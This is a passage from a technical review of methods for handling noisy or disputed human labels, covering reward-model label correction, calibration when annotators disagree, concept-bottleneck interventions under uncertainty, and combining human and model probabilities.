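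Pan and colleagues' method leaves suspicious labels out instead of estimating the probability that a label was flipped. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch, to match the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is small when the responses have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport must match everything, so wrong labels still affect training. Pan and colleagues match only a fixed share, such as 80%, and ignore the rest, where the mismatch is largest. If a hundred similar refusals are labeled "good" and one is labeled "bad", the "bad" label will probably have no influence.

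With 20% of the labels flipped, the correction reduced the reward model's average squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063, while the best of 15 rival methods reached 0.066. When Pan and colleagues used the reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot's safety score on one benchmark rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

The method assumes that similar responses deserve similar labels. If two medical answers differ only in the dose, the program may process them almost identically even though one is dangerous, so it might discard the dangerous answer's correct label. It could also discard a minority's honest preferences. The method uses Cleanlab's estimate to set the share of labels it leaves out, so on HH-RLHF it would ignore 39% of the labels, and many of those may be right. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the item, but they describe the flips in their own tests with only two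 rates, one for positive labels and one for negative.

### Artificial flips and real annotators

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from labels that researchers flipped themselves. This includes the movie review experiment, the largest gains in Xu and colleagues' study and all of Pan and colleagues' comparisons of reward models. Flipping labels helps because researchers can score a correction only if they know the right answers. But they choose how many labels to flip and in what pattern. In some tests they flip 40% of the labels, well above the more cautious estimates of the error rate in real data, and a method that finds an artificial pattern may miss a tired annotator's mistakes.

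In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in which several people had judged each comparison, instead of flipping labels artificially. They applied Dawid–Skene with three possible answers (A is better, B is better or a tie) to estimate the true preference for each pair and the reliability of each annotator. They dropped the pairs that came out as ties and gave the rest more weight when reliable annotators agreed. The weight never falls below one half, so even a pair that splits the annotators evenly has considerable influence.

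They added this procedure to three training methods, including DPO, with two language models and both datasets. It raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, in all 12 combinations. It also improved results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, in 10 of the 12. Many of the gains were small. With DPO and Llama 3, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Using only the Dawid–Skene labels raised it to 37.5%, and using only the weights raised it to 35.8%.

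Part of the benefit may come from dropping close pairs instead of correcting mistakes. In MultiPref, the larger group, with 227 annotators, Dawid–Skene classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. Discarding the pairs with the lowest stated confidence also helped, but raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to only 36.1%. This was a limited test of stated confidence, because Huang and colleagues neither corrected it for each annotator nor used it to make soft labels.

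The reliability scores have weaknesses too. The lowest ones in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few items. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all judgments in the same position on the list as coming from one person. Because the method assumes one true preference per pair, it can also give low scores to people who simply have unusual tastes.

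A more direct test would be to have careful experts relabel a random sample of real comparisons and mark which original choices were mistakes and which were reasonable preferences. Developers could then measure the noise rate in their data and check whether a correction fixes the mistakes without changing the reasonable minority choices.

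## Recalibrating a trained model when human labels disagree

Cleaning up labels or changing the loss helps only before a model is trained. After training, developers can still adjust the model's probabilities without changing the rest of it. They fit the adjustment on a calibration set of labeled items that the model did not train on. When annotators disagree about those items, developers have to decide what counts as a right answer. The wrong choice can make the model's probabilities worse even though the usual test shows an improvement.

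### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores z by the same number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model gives a picture scores of 4 for truck, 2 for automobile and 0 for ship.

| Temperature | Truck | Automobile | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 (no change) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
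| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration set. The set doesn't need many items because they are fitting only one number.

Using one temperature for every item also limits what the method can fix. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a study of language models, reports that temperatures mostly between 5 and 10 lowered ECE by reducing confidence on all questions alike. The models' confidence remained a poor guide to which of their answers were right.

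### How voted labels mislead

Suppose 70% of annotators would call each of a hundred blurry pictures a truck and 30% would call it an automobile. The model scores truck 2 points higher than automobile, which gives truck a probability of 88%. A majority vote labels all hundred pictures "truck". When the scores are divided by a temperature T, the loss on each picture is −log σ(2 / T), which keeps falling as T approaches 0, so fitting T to these labels makes the model more certain. With the vote shares as the target, the loss is lowest when σ(2 / T) = 0.7, or T = 2 / log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 2.4.

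The final temperature is a compromise between pictures that annotators disagree on and clear ones. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that using majority-vote labels always makes this temperature too low when the model is more confident in the majority answer than the annotators' votes justify.

Tao and colleagues demonstrate the effect with artificial points in three clusters. All annotators agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% choose one class and 30% choose another, so the voted label is always the first class. They trained a small network on the voted labels, then used voted labels again to recalibrate it in three ways: temperature scaling; Platt scaling, which multiplies each score by a fitted number and adds another; and histogram binning, which replaces the predictions in each bin with the observed frequency.

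| Recalibration on voted labels | ECE against voted labels | ECE against the annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

For the last column, they drew one annotator's answer at random for each point, calculated the ECE and averaged the results of 100 such draws. Temperature scaling set the temperature to 0.62, which made the network more confident, but a team that checked only the middle column would conclude that all three methods had worked. Most of the remaining error was in the middle cluster. If a third of the points are there, complete certainty about them would cause an error of 0.30 / 3 = 10%, close to the error that remained after each of the three methods.

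Real networks are often so overconfident that temperature scaling gives a temperature above 1 even when fitted to voted labels. This reduces the overconfidence, but not by enough. For one network on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 51 labels each, fitting to voted labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to vote shares gave 3.18.

The same problem affects prediction sets, which list several possible answers and should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a dermatology case study, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) found that sets calibrated on voted labels left out critical conditions far too often.

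### Remedies for different kinds of data

If developers have everyone's votes on each item, they can fit the temperature to the vote shares. They can also use a more flexible adjustment, such as Dirichlet-Soft, which Tao and colleagues recommend as the default. It calculates each new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant. With ten categories, it has 110 numbers to fit instead of one, so it can learn which categories people tend to confuse.

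A project with one annotation per item can do almost as well if a randomly chosen person labeled each item, because the average loss is the same as with vote shares, as it is when training on sampled votes. On CIFAR-10H, one random annotation per picture gave a temperature of 3.17 and an ECE of 1.53%, compared with 3.18 and 1.51% for the full vote shares. One random annotation per picture is therefore more useful for fitting a temperature than the majority vote of 51 people.

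For projects that have kept only the voted labels, Tao and colleagues propose smoothing each label by an amount that depends on how uncertain the model is. If the model gives the voted answer an average probability of 80%, they spread the other 20% evenly over all the categories. With ten categories, the target becomes 82% for the voted answer and 2% for each of the others. The developers then fit the temperature to these targets.

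Tao and colleagues tested the remedies on four benchmarks, with two networks on each. The table shows the ECE against the annotator distribution.

| Benchmark and network | Temperature, voted labels | Dirichlet-Soft, all annotations | Temperature, one annotation | Temperature, smoothed voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 1.25% | 1.45% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.48% | 0.72% | 0.81% | 2.37% |
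| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55% | 2.57% | 2.82% | 4.16% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63% | 3.19% | 3.20% | 2.65% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 18.72% | 8.35% | 10.09% | 9.34% |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 17.04% | 6.32% | 7.47% | 15.49% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 22.25% | 3.94% | 5.07% | 5.05% |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 24.65% | 3.18% | 3.28% | 7.36% |

The gains come more from the choice of target than from the flexibility of the method. When Tao and colleagues fitted the same flexible adjustment to voted labels, it did worse than a single temperature in seven of the eight cases.

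Smoothing is the least reliable remedy because it depends on the model that needs correcting. On ISIC 2019, one network's uncertainty poorly matched the annotators' disagreement, and smoothing set the temperature at 3.98, while the temperature based on vote shares was 2.68. But replacing the model's estimate with a fixed 10% can be worse than not smoothing. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10H, using the fixed value raised one network's ECE from 3.90% to 7.44%.

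Only CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have real annotators. For the two skin-image datasets, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, Tao and colleagues simulated five or nine annotators per image. For ISIC 2019, they used a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions. The simulated labels therefore have the same expected split for a textbook melanoma as for a doubtful one, whereas real dermatologists would disagree more about the doubtful one. Tao and colleagues advise caution about the size of the errors on these two benchmarks but expect the ranking of the methods to hold. The ChaosNLI figures may also be higher than for ordinary text, because its creators picked sentence pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

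### The dispute over ECE

Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that ECE is unsound for questions that divide people. They imagine a perfect model that reproduces the vote shares in ChaosNLI exactly. Its top answer always matches the majority vote, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is rightly lower because the annotators were divided. This gap between confidence and accuracy gives the perfect model an ECE of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, and the 0.03 RoBERTa reaches after temperature scaling.

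As one alternative, Baan and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions on each item:

DistCE = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − tₖ|.

Here pₖ is the model's probability for answer k, and tₖ is the share of annotators who chose it. The distance equals 1 minus the soft accuracy described earlier. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It made extreme errors rarer, but the model's predictions matched the annotators exactly on fewer items. Baan and colleagues also measure whether the model's uncertainty matches the annotators' and whether it ranks the answers in the same order as they do.

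Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of voted labels but keep ECE, measuring it against the label of a randomly drawn annotator. The perfect model matches that label as often as its confidence implies, so its ECE is zero apart from sampling noise. In practice, ECE then shows how far a model's confidence exceeds the chance that a random annotator would agree. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) had already extended calibration error to medical cases with several diagnoses each.

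In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) modifies expected calibration error (ECE) by replacing the share of positive labels in each bin with the average soft label. A model whose predictions match the soft labels then scores exactly zero, even on a small sample. With hard labels, SMECE is the same as ECE.

Leznik also makes a stronger claim, that ECE gives an overconfident model a better score, but this is mistaken because ECE averages over a bin before comparing predictions with outcomes. He argues that if the true probability is 51%, ECE penalizes a prediction of 51% by about 50 percentage points on average and so gives a better score to a prediction of 99%. This would be true if ECE compared each prediction with its own outcome. But about 51 out of 100 such items will be positive, so the gap is roughly zero for a model that predicts 51% and 48 points for one that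 predicts 99%. Elsewhere in the paper, Leznik shows that a perfect model's ECE against randomly drawn labels shrinks to zero as data accumulates. It stays above zero, at 0.115 in his simulation, only when a threshold turns every probability into a yes or no, as majority voting does.

So the argument against ECE is an argument against voted labels, except that ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose annotators split 90/10 on half of the items and 50/50 on the other half, and the model predicts 70/30 for all of them. SMECE and ECE against a random annotator's label are then both zero, while DistCE is 0.2 for every item.

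ECE can also fail to reflect improvements. *TwinTrack* (2026) recalibrated a model that outlines structures in medical scans, using the average response of several experts. The calibration curve moved much closer to the diagonal, but the ECE hardly changed because few predictions were in the range that improved.

DistCE's own weakness is that it needs many votes per item. With a single vote, the distance is 1 minus the model's probability for that vote. On a 70/30 question, a model that answers 70/30 then has an average distance of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.30 of a model that is certain of the majority answer. A proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. Most projects can reasonably use ECE against a random annotator and cross-entropy on the same labels. DistCE is a useful addition if dozens of people have labeled each item.

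### When there is one true answer

Calibrating to the annotator distribution treats every annotator's answer as legitimate. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) assume instead that each yes-or-no question has one true answer, which annotators sometimes get wrong.

The radiologists in the earlier example say "yes" to 80% of X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 X-rays a 90% chance of pneumonia. Ninety of the patients have it, but a radiologist will say "yes" to only about 73. Compared with the radiologist's labels, the model looks overconfident by 17 points. Recalibrating it to 73% would make it underestimate the chance of pneumonia by 17 points.

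Noise-corrected ECE applies the earlier correction for known error rates to each label. If A is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the corrected label is

U = (A − f) / (s − f),

where s is the rate of "yes" on true positives and f is the rate on true negatives. With the radiologist's rates, a "yes" counts as 1.29 and a "no" as −0.14. These values make no sense for a single patient, but 73 of the first and 27 of the second average 0.90, which is the true share. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE. When several people label each item, the method averages their corrected labels and can give more weight to the more reliable annotators.

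Developers can also use the corrected labels to recalibrate the model. They can fit temperature or Platt scaling to these labels, or replace every prediction in a bin with the bin's average corrected label, setting averages below 0 to 0 and averages above 1 to 1.

Projects seldom know annotators' error rates, and estimating them requires further assumptions. One is that an annotator's error rates may depend on the true answer but not on the model's score. This assumption fails if people make more mistakes on X-rays that are also hard for the model. Another, shared with Dawid–Skene, is that annotators make their mistakes independently. A third is needed to rule out a solution with the two true answers swapped, for example that one annotator says "yes" more often for sick patients than for healthy ones.

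Under these assumptions, three annotators are enough for Dawid–Skene to recover the rates from the votes alone. Two annotators provide only three observations (how often each says "yes" and how often both do) for five unknowns: two error rates per annotator and the true share of positives. Hanada and Futami solve this by splitting the items into those with high and low model scores. This gives six observations for six unknowns, because the share of positives differs between the groups but the error rates stay the same. A single annotator does not provide enough information.

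Hanada and Futami tested recalibration on four real datasets, on subjects such as income and credit default, and simulated two to four annotators who made mistakes at fixed rates. Before recalibration, the models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.03% against the true labels.

| Recalibration method | ECE after fitting to raw annotations | ECE after fitting to corrected labels |
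|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 14.79% | 6.27% |
| Platt scaling | 12.04% | 2.51% |
| Fixed bins | 10.05% | 1.37% |

With raw annotations, all three methods left the models worse calibrated than no recalibration. With the correction, they improved calibration on average, although corrected temperature scaling still raised the ECE on one dataset from 10.65% to 12.09%. The test conditions were favorable because the simulated annotators satisfied the method's assumptions. Noise-corrected ECE also overstates small errors. In another simulation, it averaged 1.3% for a perfectly calibrated model, even with 8,000 examples.

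In a test with real annotators, Hanada and Futami used CIFAR-10N, which has three human labels for each CIFAR-10 picture. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and treated the original CIFAR-10 labels as the truth.

| Recalibration with fixed bins | ECE against original labels | ECE against annotators' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13% | 2.83% |
| Fitted to raw annotations | 4.35% | 0.45% |
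| Fitted to corrected labels | 0.47% | 4.29% |

Each adjustment looks excellent when measured by the standard it was fitted to and harmful when measured by the other standard. Noise-corrected ECE, which uses only the annotators' labels, gave 2.4%, 4.7% and 0.5% for the three rows, close to the errors against the original labels. This closeness is encouraging because an earlier study of these annotations found that mistakes depended on the picture, which may violate the method's assumptions. However, telling a frog from a truck is easy, and the method may do less well on tasks where experts tend to make the same mistakes.

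### Choosing the target

The two approaches can give different results for the same data. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 90% probability on a group of items, and annotators say "yes" 73% of the time. The model should stay at 90% if the question is whether a patient has pneumonia and the radiologists' error rates are those given above. It should move to 73% if the question is whether a remark is offensive, because there is no hidden answer that the annotators who said "no" could have missed.

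If later evidence, such as a biopsy, a CT scan or a repaid loan, could prove an annotator wrong, the target is the true answer. The best option is to obtain that evidence for a random sample of items and fit the temperature to it, which avoids assumptions about the annotators. Without such a sample, developers can use corrected labels if they have reason to believe that mistakes are mostly independent. If no evidence could settle the question, the target is the distribution of annotators' labels. Hanada and Futami acknowledge this limit, since their method requires disagreement to come from imperfect measurement and not from equally valid answers.

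By this test, skin lesions are a questionable example for Tao and colleagues. They treat disagreement between dermatologists as part of the task, but a biopsy can usually show whether a lesion is malignant. If 40% of dermatologists would call a lesion malignant, the chance of cancer might be 10% or 90%, depending on what the other 60% overlooked. The patient needs to know the chance of cancer. The 40% still helps a clinic decide whether to ask for a second opinion, so developers also have to consider how people will use the number.

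The same applies to stated confidence. Leznik gives the example of a radiologist who is 70% confident that a scan shows a malignant tumor, and Leznik treats that 70% as the right target. A model that perfectly reproduces the radiologist's confidence has a SMECE of zero, even if the radiologist is badly overconfident. Where biopsy results exist, they should be the test of whether 70% was justified.

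Developers who can't tell which target applies can start by fitting a temperature to each. If the best temperature seems to be 2 for the true answers and 3 for the annotator distribution, using 2 lowers the cross-entropy for both and is a safe first step. If one fit would make the model more confident and the other less, it is better to leave the model alone until someone has examined the disputed items. The developers can ask annotators in the minority to look again at a random sample of these items, preferably after reading the others' reasons. Frequent changes of mind suggest that the original labels were mistakes, while annotators who stand by their answers probably hold a different view.

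Many datasets contain both kinds of question. A moderation dataset might ask whether a post names a private individual, which someone can check, and whether it is cruel. Each question needs its own adjustment. The choice of target matters only where people disagree, because the two targets are the same for items that everyone labels correctly. Developers should name the target next to each ECE. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, does this for four targets, including the human majority and an individual human.

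### Retraining or a later adjustment

Developers who want a model to reflect the distribution of annotators' labels could also retrain it on soft labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this adds, using 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators considered cyberbullying. Annotators had graded the comments as mild, moderate or severe, and all five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of them.

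The researchers trained two versions of the same model, one on majority labels and one on vote shares. They compared the predictions with the annotators' votes using the Brier score, which is based on squared differences. Even a model that exactly predicted the vote shares among all possible annotators would score about 0.069 instead of zero, because five votes are only a sample. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap to 0.069 each step closes.

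| Training and adjustment | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels, then a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority labels, then a flexible map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels, then a 12-number map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Vote shares, then the same 12-number map | 0.137 | 70% |

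The 12-number map works like Dirichlet-Soft. Retraining on vote shares added only three percentage points to what the map had achieved. Without the map, the retrained model scored 0.155, worse than the adjusted model that had never trained on vote shares. A temperature fitted to majority labels helped here, unlike in the three-cluster example, because the original model was so overconfident that fitting even to majority labels reduced its confidence.

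Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets. On EPIC, where people judged whether texts were ironic, temperature scaling and the map each achieved 63% of the possible improvement, and retraining raised this to 67%. On ConvAbuse, which grades abuse in conversations with chatbots, temperature scaling achieved 27%, the map 22% and retraining 32%. The ConvAbuse result contradicts the paper's claim that temperature scaling recovers most of the possible improvement on all three datasets. Later adjustment did account for most of the improvement achieved on each dataset, but on ConvAbuse every method missed at least two-thirds of the possible improvement.

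The map also worked with one label per comment instead of five. Its Brier score was 0.146, the same as with all the votes in that comparison, which agrees with Tao and colleagues' result for a single random annotation. A company that already has a model in use and has stored individual labels can therefore fit such a map at almost no cost. Retraining for three to ten percentage points is harder to justify, but a company that is training a new model anyway may as well use soft labels.

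A better match on average does not show which comments will divide people. Bisharat and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to identify contested comments, but it did little better than chance (an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for random guessing), and the map did not improve the result. The model's confidence was still useful for deciding which comments to send to human moderators. With the 30% of comments on which the model was least confident sent to moderators, its accuracy on the rest was 77.0%. Adding perfect knowledge of how much the annotators had disagreed raised that only to 77.2%.

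Recalibration also cannot represent groups who see the same text differently. On EPIC, the majority of men and the majority of women gave different answers for 26% of the texts. A model trained on vote shares matched both groups slightly better than a recalibrated majority-trained model, but it still matched women's answers less well than men's, by almost the same margin as the recalibrated model. Both models give one distribution per text, so neither can be right about both groups when they differ. Predicting each group's answers separately would solve this, but it requires a record of who gave each label, which the Instagram dataset doesn't have.

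## Letting an unsure person correct a running model

Recalibration changes a model's probabilities for every case of a certain kind, so it doesn't help a radiologist who notices that the model missed a lesion in one X-ray. The radiologist needs a way to correct that case on the spot, and may not be certain that the correction is right.

### Overwriting a feature

Concept-based models allow such corrections because they work in two steps. The first estimates human-readable features, or concepts, such as whether an X-ray shows a lesion, and the second calculates the answer from those estimates. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) set out the standard version. When a person replaces an estimate with their own value, known as a concept intervention, the second step recalculates the answer from that value and the model's other estimates.

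People usually enter 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". But the model's own estimate is a probability, so a person could also enter 0.7. The effect depends on the second step. The table compares two possible versions, where c is the probability of a lesion and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Value of c | Chance of disease, σ(4c − 2) | Chance of disease, σ(20c − 10) |
|---|---|---|
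| 0.3 (the model's estimate) | 31% | 2% |
| 1 (a certain correction) | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 (an unsure correction) | 69% | 98% |
| What 70% confidence justifies | 65% | 70% |

If someone is 70% sure the lesion is present, the model's answer should be 70% of its answer for "present" plus 30% of its answer for "absent", as in the last row. The first version comes close to this, but the second answers almost as if the person were certain. Training tends to produce the second version when a lesion nearly determines the diagnosis.

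A developer can avoid this by running the second step with the feature at 1 and again at 0, then averaging the two answers, weighted by the person's probability. Ten doubtful features would need 1,024 runs, or a random sample of them. Entering the probability directly is simpler. It is sometimes easier than entering a certain answer, because some versions of the original model pass log-odds to the second step, where 0.7 becomes 0.85 but 1 becomes infinite.

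*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) describes a newer type, the concept embedding model, which represents each feature with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model blends the two lists according to the probability that the feature is present.

### The 2023 experiments

Collins and colleagues tested how both types of model handle unsure corrections, starting with artificial doubt, which they could control. Each example contained ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the model had to count the 1s. The features were the digits themselves. The simulated person entered a random value between 1 − δ and 1 for each 1, and between 0 and δ for each 0. The researchers blurred each digit to match its value by blending it with the opposite digit.

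Models trained only on fully certain values benefited much less from these corrections, even when δ was low. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell sharply at δ = 0.6. At that setting, the entry for a 1 averages 0.7 and the entry for a 0 averages 0.3. The entries for nine 1s and one 0 would then add up to about 6.6 instead of 9, which may help explain the drop.

Training on uncertain values partly offset the drop in performance. When δ was 0.4 or 0.6 in testing, models trained at 0.2 or 0.4 performed better than models trained without uncertainty, so the training and testing levels did not have to match. Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse, and Collins and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" at a moderate level.

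The researchers next used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 14 labels. The model had to predict the label "no finding" from the other 13. Artificial doubt again made corrections less useful, and training with doubt again restored some of their value. CheXpert also marks some findings as uncertain. Entering 0 for these made them look the same as absent findings, and predictions improved when the researchers entered a higher value. Training on the uncertain marks changed little, perhaps because they made up only about 5% of the annotations.

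The third test used the bird photographs with the three-word confidence scale. The model had to name one of 200 species from 112 yes-or-no features. The number that the researchers chose for "probably" could greatly change accuracy. They applied the same number to every option, so if "dagger-shaped, probably" meant 70%, each of the other eight beak shapes got 30%, for a total of 310%. Corrections were much less useful when the researchers assumed that a person doubted all the options than when they assumed doubt about only a few.

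Combining all the annotators' marks for a species worked much better than using one person's marks for one photograph. Training on the combined marks also made models better at handling individual people's doubt. But the combined marks describe a typical bird of the species rather than the one in the photograph.

The last test used CUB-S, the 4,984 answers that 89 people gave by dragging bars. The models handled these detailed probabilities poorly, and training on the three-word marks only partly fixed this. The researchers also tried Skyline, an idealized method that is given the true species and the person's answers in advance and always picks the most helpful remaining correction. Its early choices improved accuracy, but the last ones, which often included the color of the bird's upper parts, lowered it.

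Collins and colleagues did not recalibrate people's probabilities before entering them, so the CUB-S results can't show how much of the harm came from the models' poor handling of intermediate values and how much from people's miscalibration. The results also come from unusually difficult photographs.

### What later work has achieved

These results date from 2023, and progress since then has been uneven. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still listed as a problem that people could only correct yes-or-no labels. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that even slightly inaccurate corrections markedly reduced accuracy. Noisy training labels also did lasting damage. A model trained with 40% noisy labels performed worse, even after every feature was perfectly corrected, than an uncorrected model trained on clean labels.

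Correcting a model's mistake can make its answer worse. Suppose the digit-counting model misreads one 1 as a 0 and one 0 as a 1. The errors cancel and its count is right, but correcting only one of them makes the count wrong. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that such harm was more common when the features did not contain everything relevant to the answer. An earlier method trained models to do well after every feature had been corrected, but it did not reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty whenever one more correction increased the loss. Using both methods greatly reduced the harm without reducing accuracy, although all the corrections in their study were right.

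*ReCBM* (2026) separates doubt from feature values by giving each feature both a probability and an uncertainty score. The researchers reversed some of the model's feature predictions, then changed only the uncertainty scores, marking wrong values as doubtful and right ones as reliable. The model's answers improved on all three datasets, even though the researchers left the wrong values in place. The test assumed someone who knew which values were wrong, so it shows how much accurate doubt could help but doesn't measure the effect of people's actual doubt.

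The most encouraging result comes from language models. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave three models the features that annotators had marked on bird photographs, but not the photographs themselves, and asked them to name the species. They repeated the test with "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" beside each feature. The table shows the macro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts every species equally.

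| Model and number of possible species | Features only | Features with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 7 species | 46.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, 8 species | 36.0% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 species | 57.7% | 63.7% |
| Phi-4-14B, 7 species | 69.2% | 73.9% |

The features were identical in both versions, so the gains must come from the words of confidence. Nobody had to choose a number for "probably". However, the task was much easier than choosing among 200 species, and when models were given the photograph, the largest gain was only 2.1 points. This suggests that people's doubt is most useful when the model has no other way to check what they report.

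Studies of real people correcting a model are rarer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two sparrow species apart. The model was right on 80% of the items they saw.

| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
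| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six features | 83% | 82% |
| The same, and people can change the features | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the features added almost nothing on average, partly because about a third of them never did. Among those who did, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than among people who saw only the model's answer. They may simply have been more motivated, although leaving out the others made no difference for emails. People changed 33% of the wrongly detected sparrow features and only 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where features such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgment, the figures were 22% and 9%. The features could only be on or off, so the study doesn't show whether letting people express doubt would have helped.

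### Combining the person's estimate with the model's

Overwriting discards the model's own estimate of the feature. If the model puts the chance of a lesion at 60% and the radiologist says 80%, the result is 80%, and it would be the same if the model's estimate were 5%. When both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the two estimates rest on independent evidence, multiplying their odds combines them correctly. The model's odds are 1.5 to 1 and the radiologist's are 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 6 to 1, or 86%.

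This assumes that the radiologist's 80% is well calibrated. If lesions are present in only 65% of the cases where the radiologist says 80%, the odds are 1.86 to 1. The combined odds are then 2.79 to 1, a probability of 74%, so correcting the radiologist's confidence lowers the result by 12 percentage points.

The general rule divides by the odds before anyone looked at the image:

combined odds = model's odds × person's odds / prior odds.

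If only a fifth of patients have lesions, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Combining the original estimates of 60% and 80% then gives odds of 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Both estimates are far above 20%, so each reflects strong evidence of a lesion. A weighted average like the one in the first section could not go above 80%.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses a similar rule when the person gives only a hard label. The rule multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by how often the person gives the label they chose when that answer is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The earlier radiologists say "yes" to 80% of X-rays that show the disease and 10% of those that don't. If the model puts the chance of disease at 60%, a "yes" gives 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 for disease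 and 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 against it, so the chance rises to 0.48 / 0.52, or 92%. A "no" lowers it to 25%. In tests on everyday images, as few as ten labeled examples were enough to estimate how often the person gives each label.

### When the person and the model share their evidence

Suppose the radiologist and the model both mistake a shadow on the X-ray for a lesion. Multiplying their odds counts the shadow twice. In the extreme case, the radiologist has already considered all the evidence the model used, and the right answer is the radiologist's own 80%, not 86%. Double counting is a particular danger in concept interventions because people normally see the model's estimate before they correct it. Asking for their estimate first would help keep the two independent.

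*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rule of Kerrigan and colleagues can make a correct probability wrong. If the model already gives the correct probability for each image and the person sees only that image, the person's label adds no information, but the rule still changes the probability.

They tested this by varying the temperature of image classifiers and combining each version with people's labels. On photographs of everyday objects, which both the people and the models could see, the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined result. They then used skin images with simulated people. When the simulated person knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model did give the best combined result. Recalibrating the model may therefore make the combined answer worse if the person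 and the model rely on the same evidence.

One remedy is to learn from past cases how much weight each estimate deserves:

log combined odds = w₀ + w₁ × log model's odds + w₂ × log person's odds.

With even prior odds and independent, calibrated estimates, w₀ is 0 and both weights are 1, which gives the 86% above. If past cases show that both weights should be 0.6, the result is 75%. The fitted weights account for both shared evidence and overconfidence.

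### Does the person's confidence improve the result?

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test. In it, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image networks classified the same photographs. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the correlation between the confidence of two classifiers, whether people or networks. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person and a network therefore usually provide more independent evidence than two people do.

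The researchers measured the accuracy of person-and-network pairs with and without each kind of confidence. All the figures below include a correction for typical mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs.

| Distortion | Both kinds of confidence | Only the network's | Only the person's | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Second | 90.6% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
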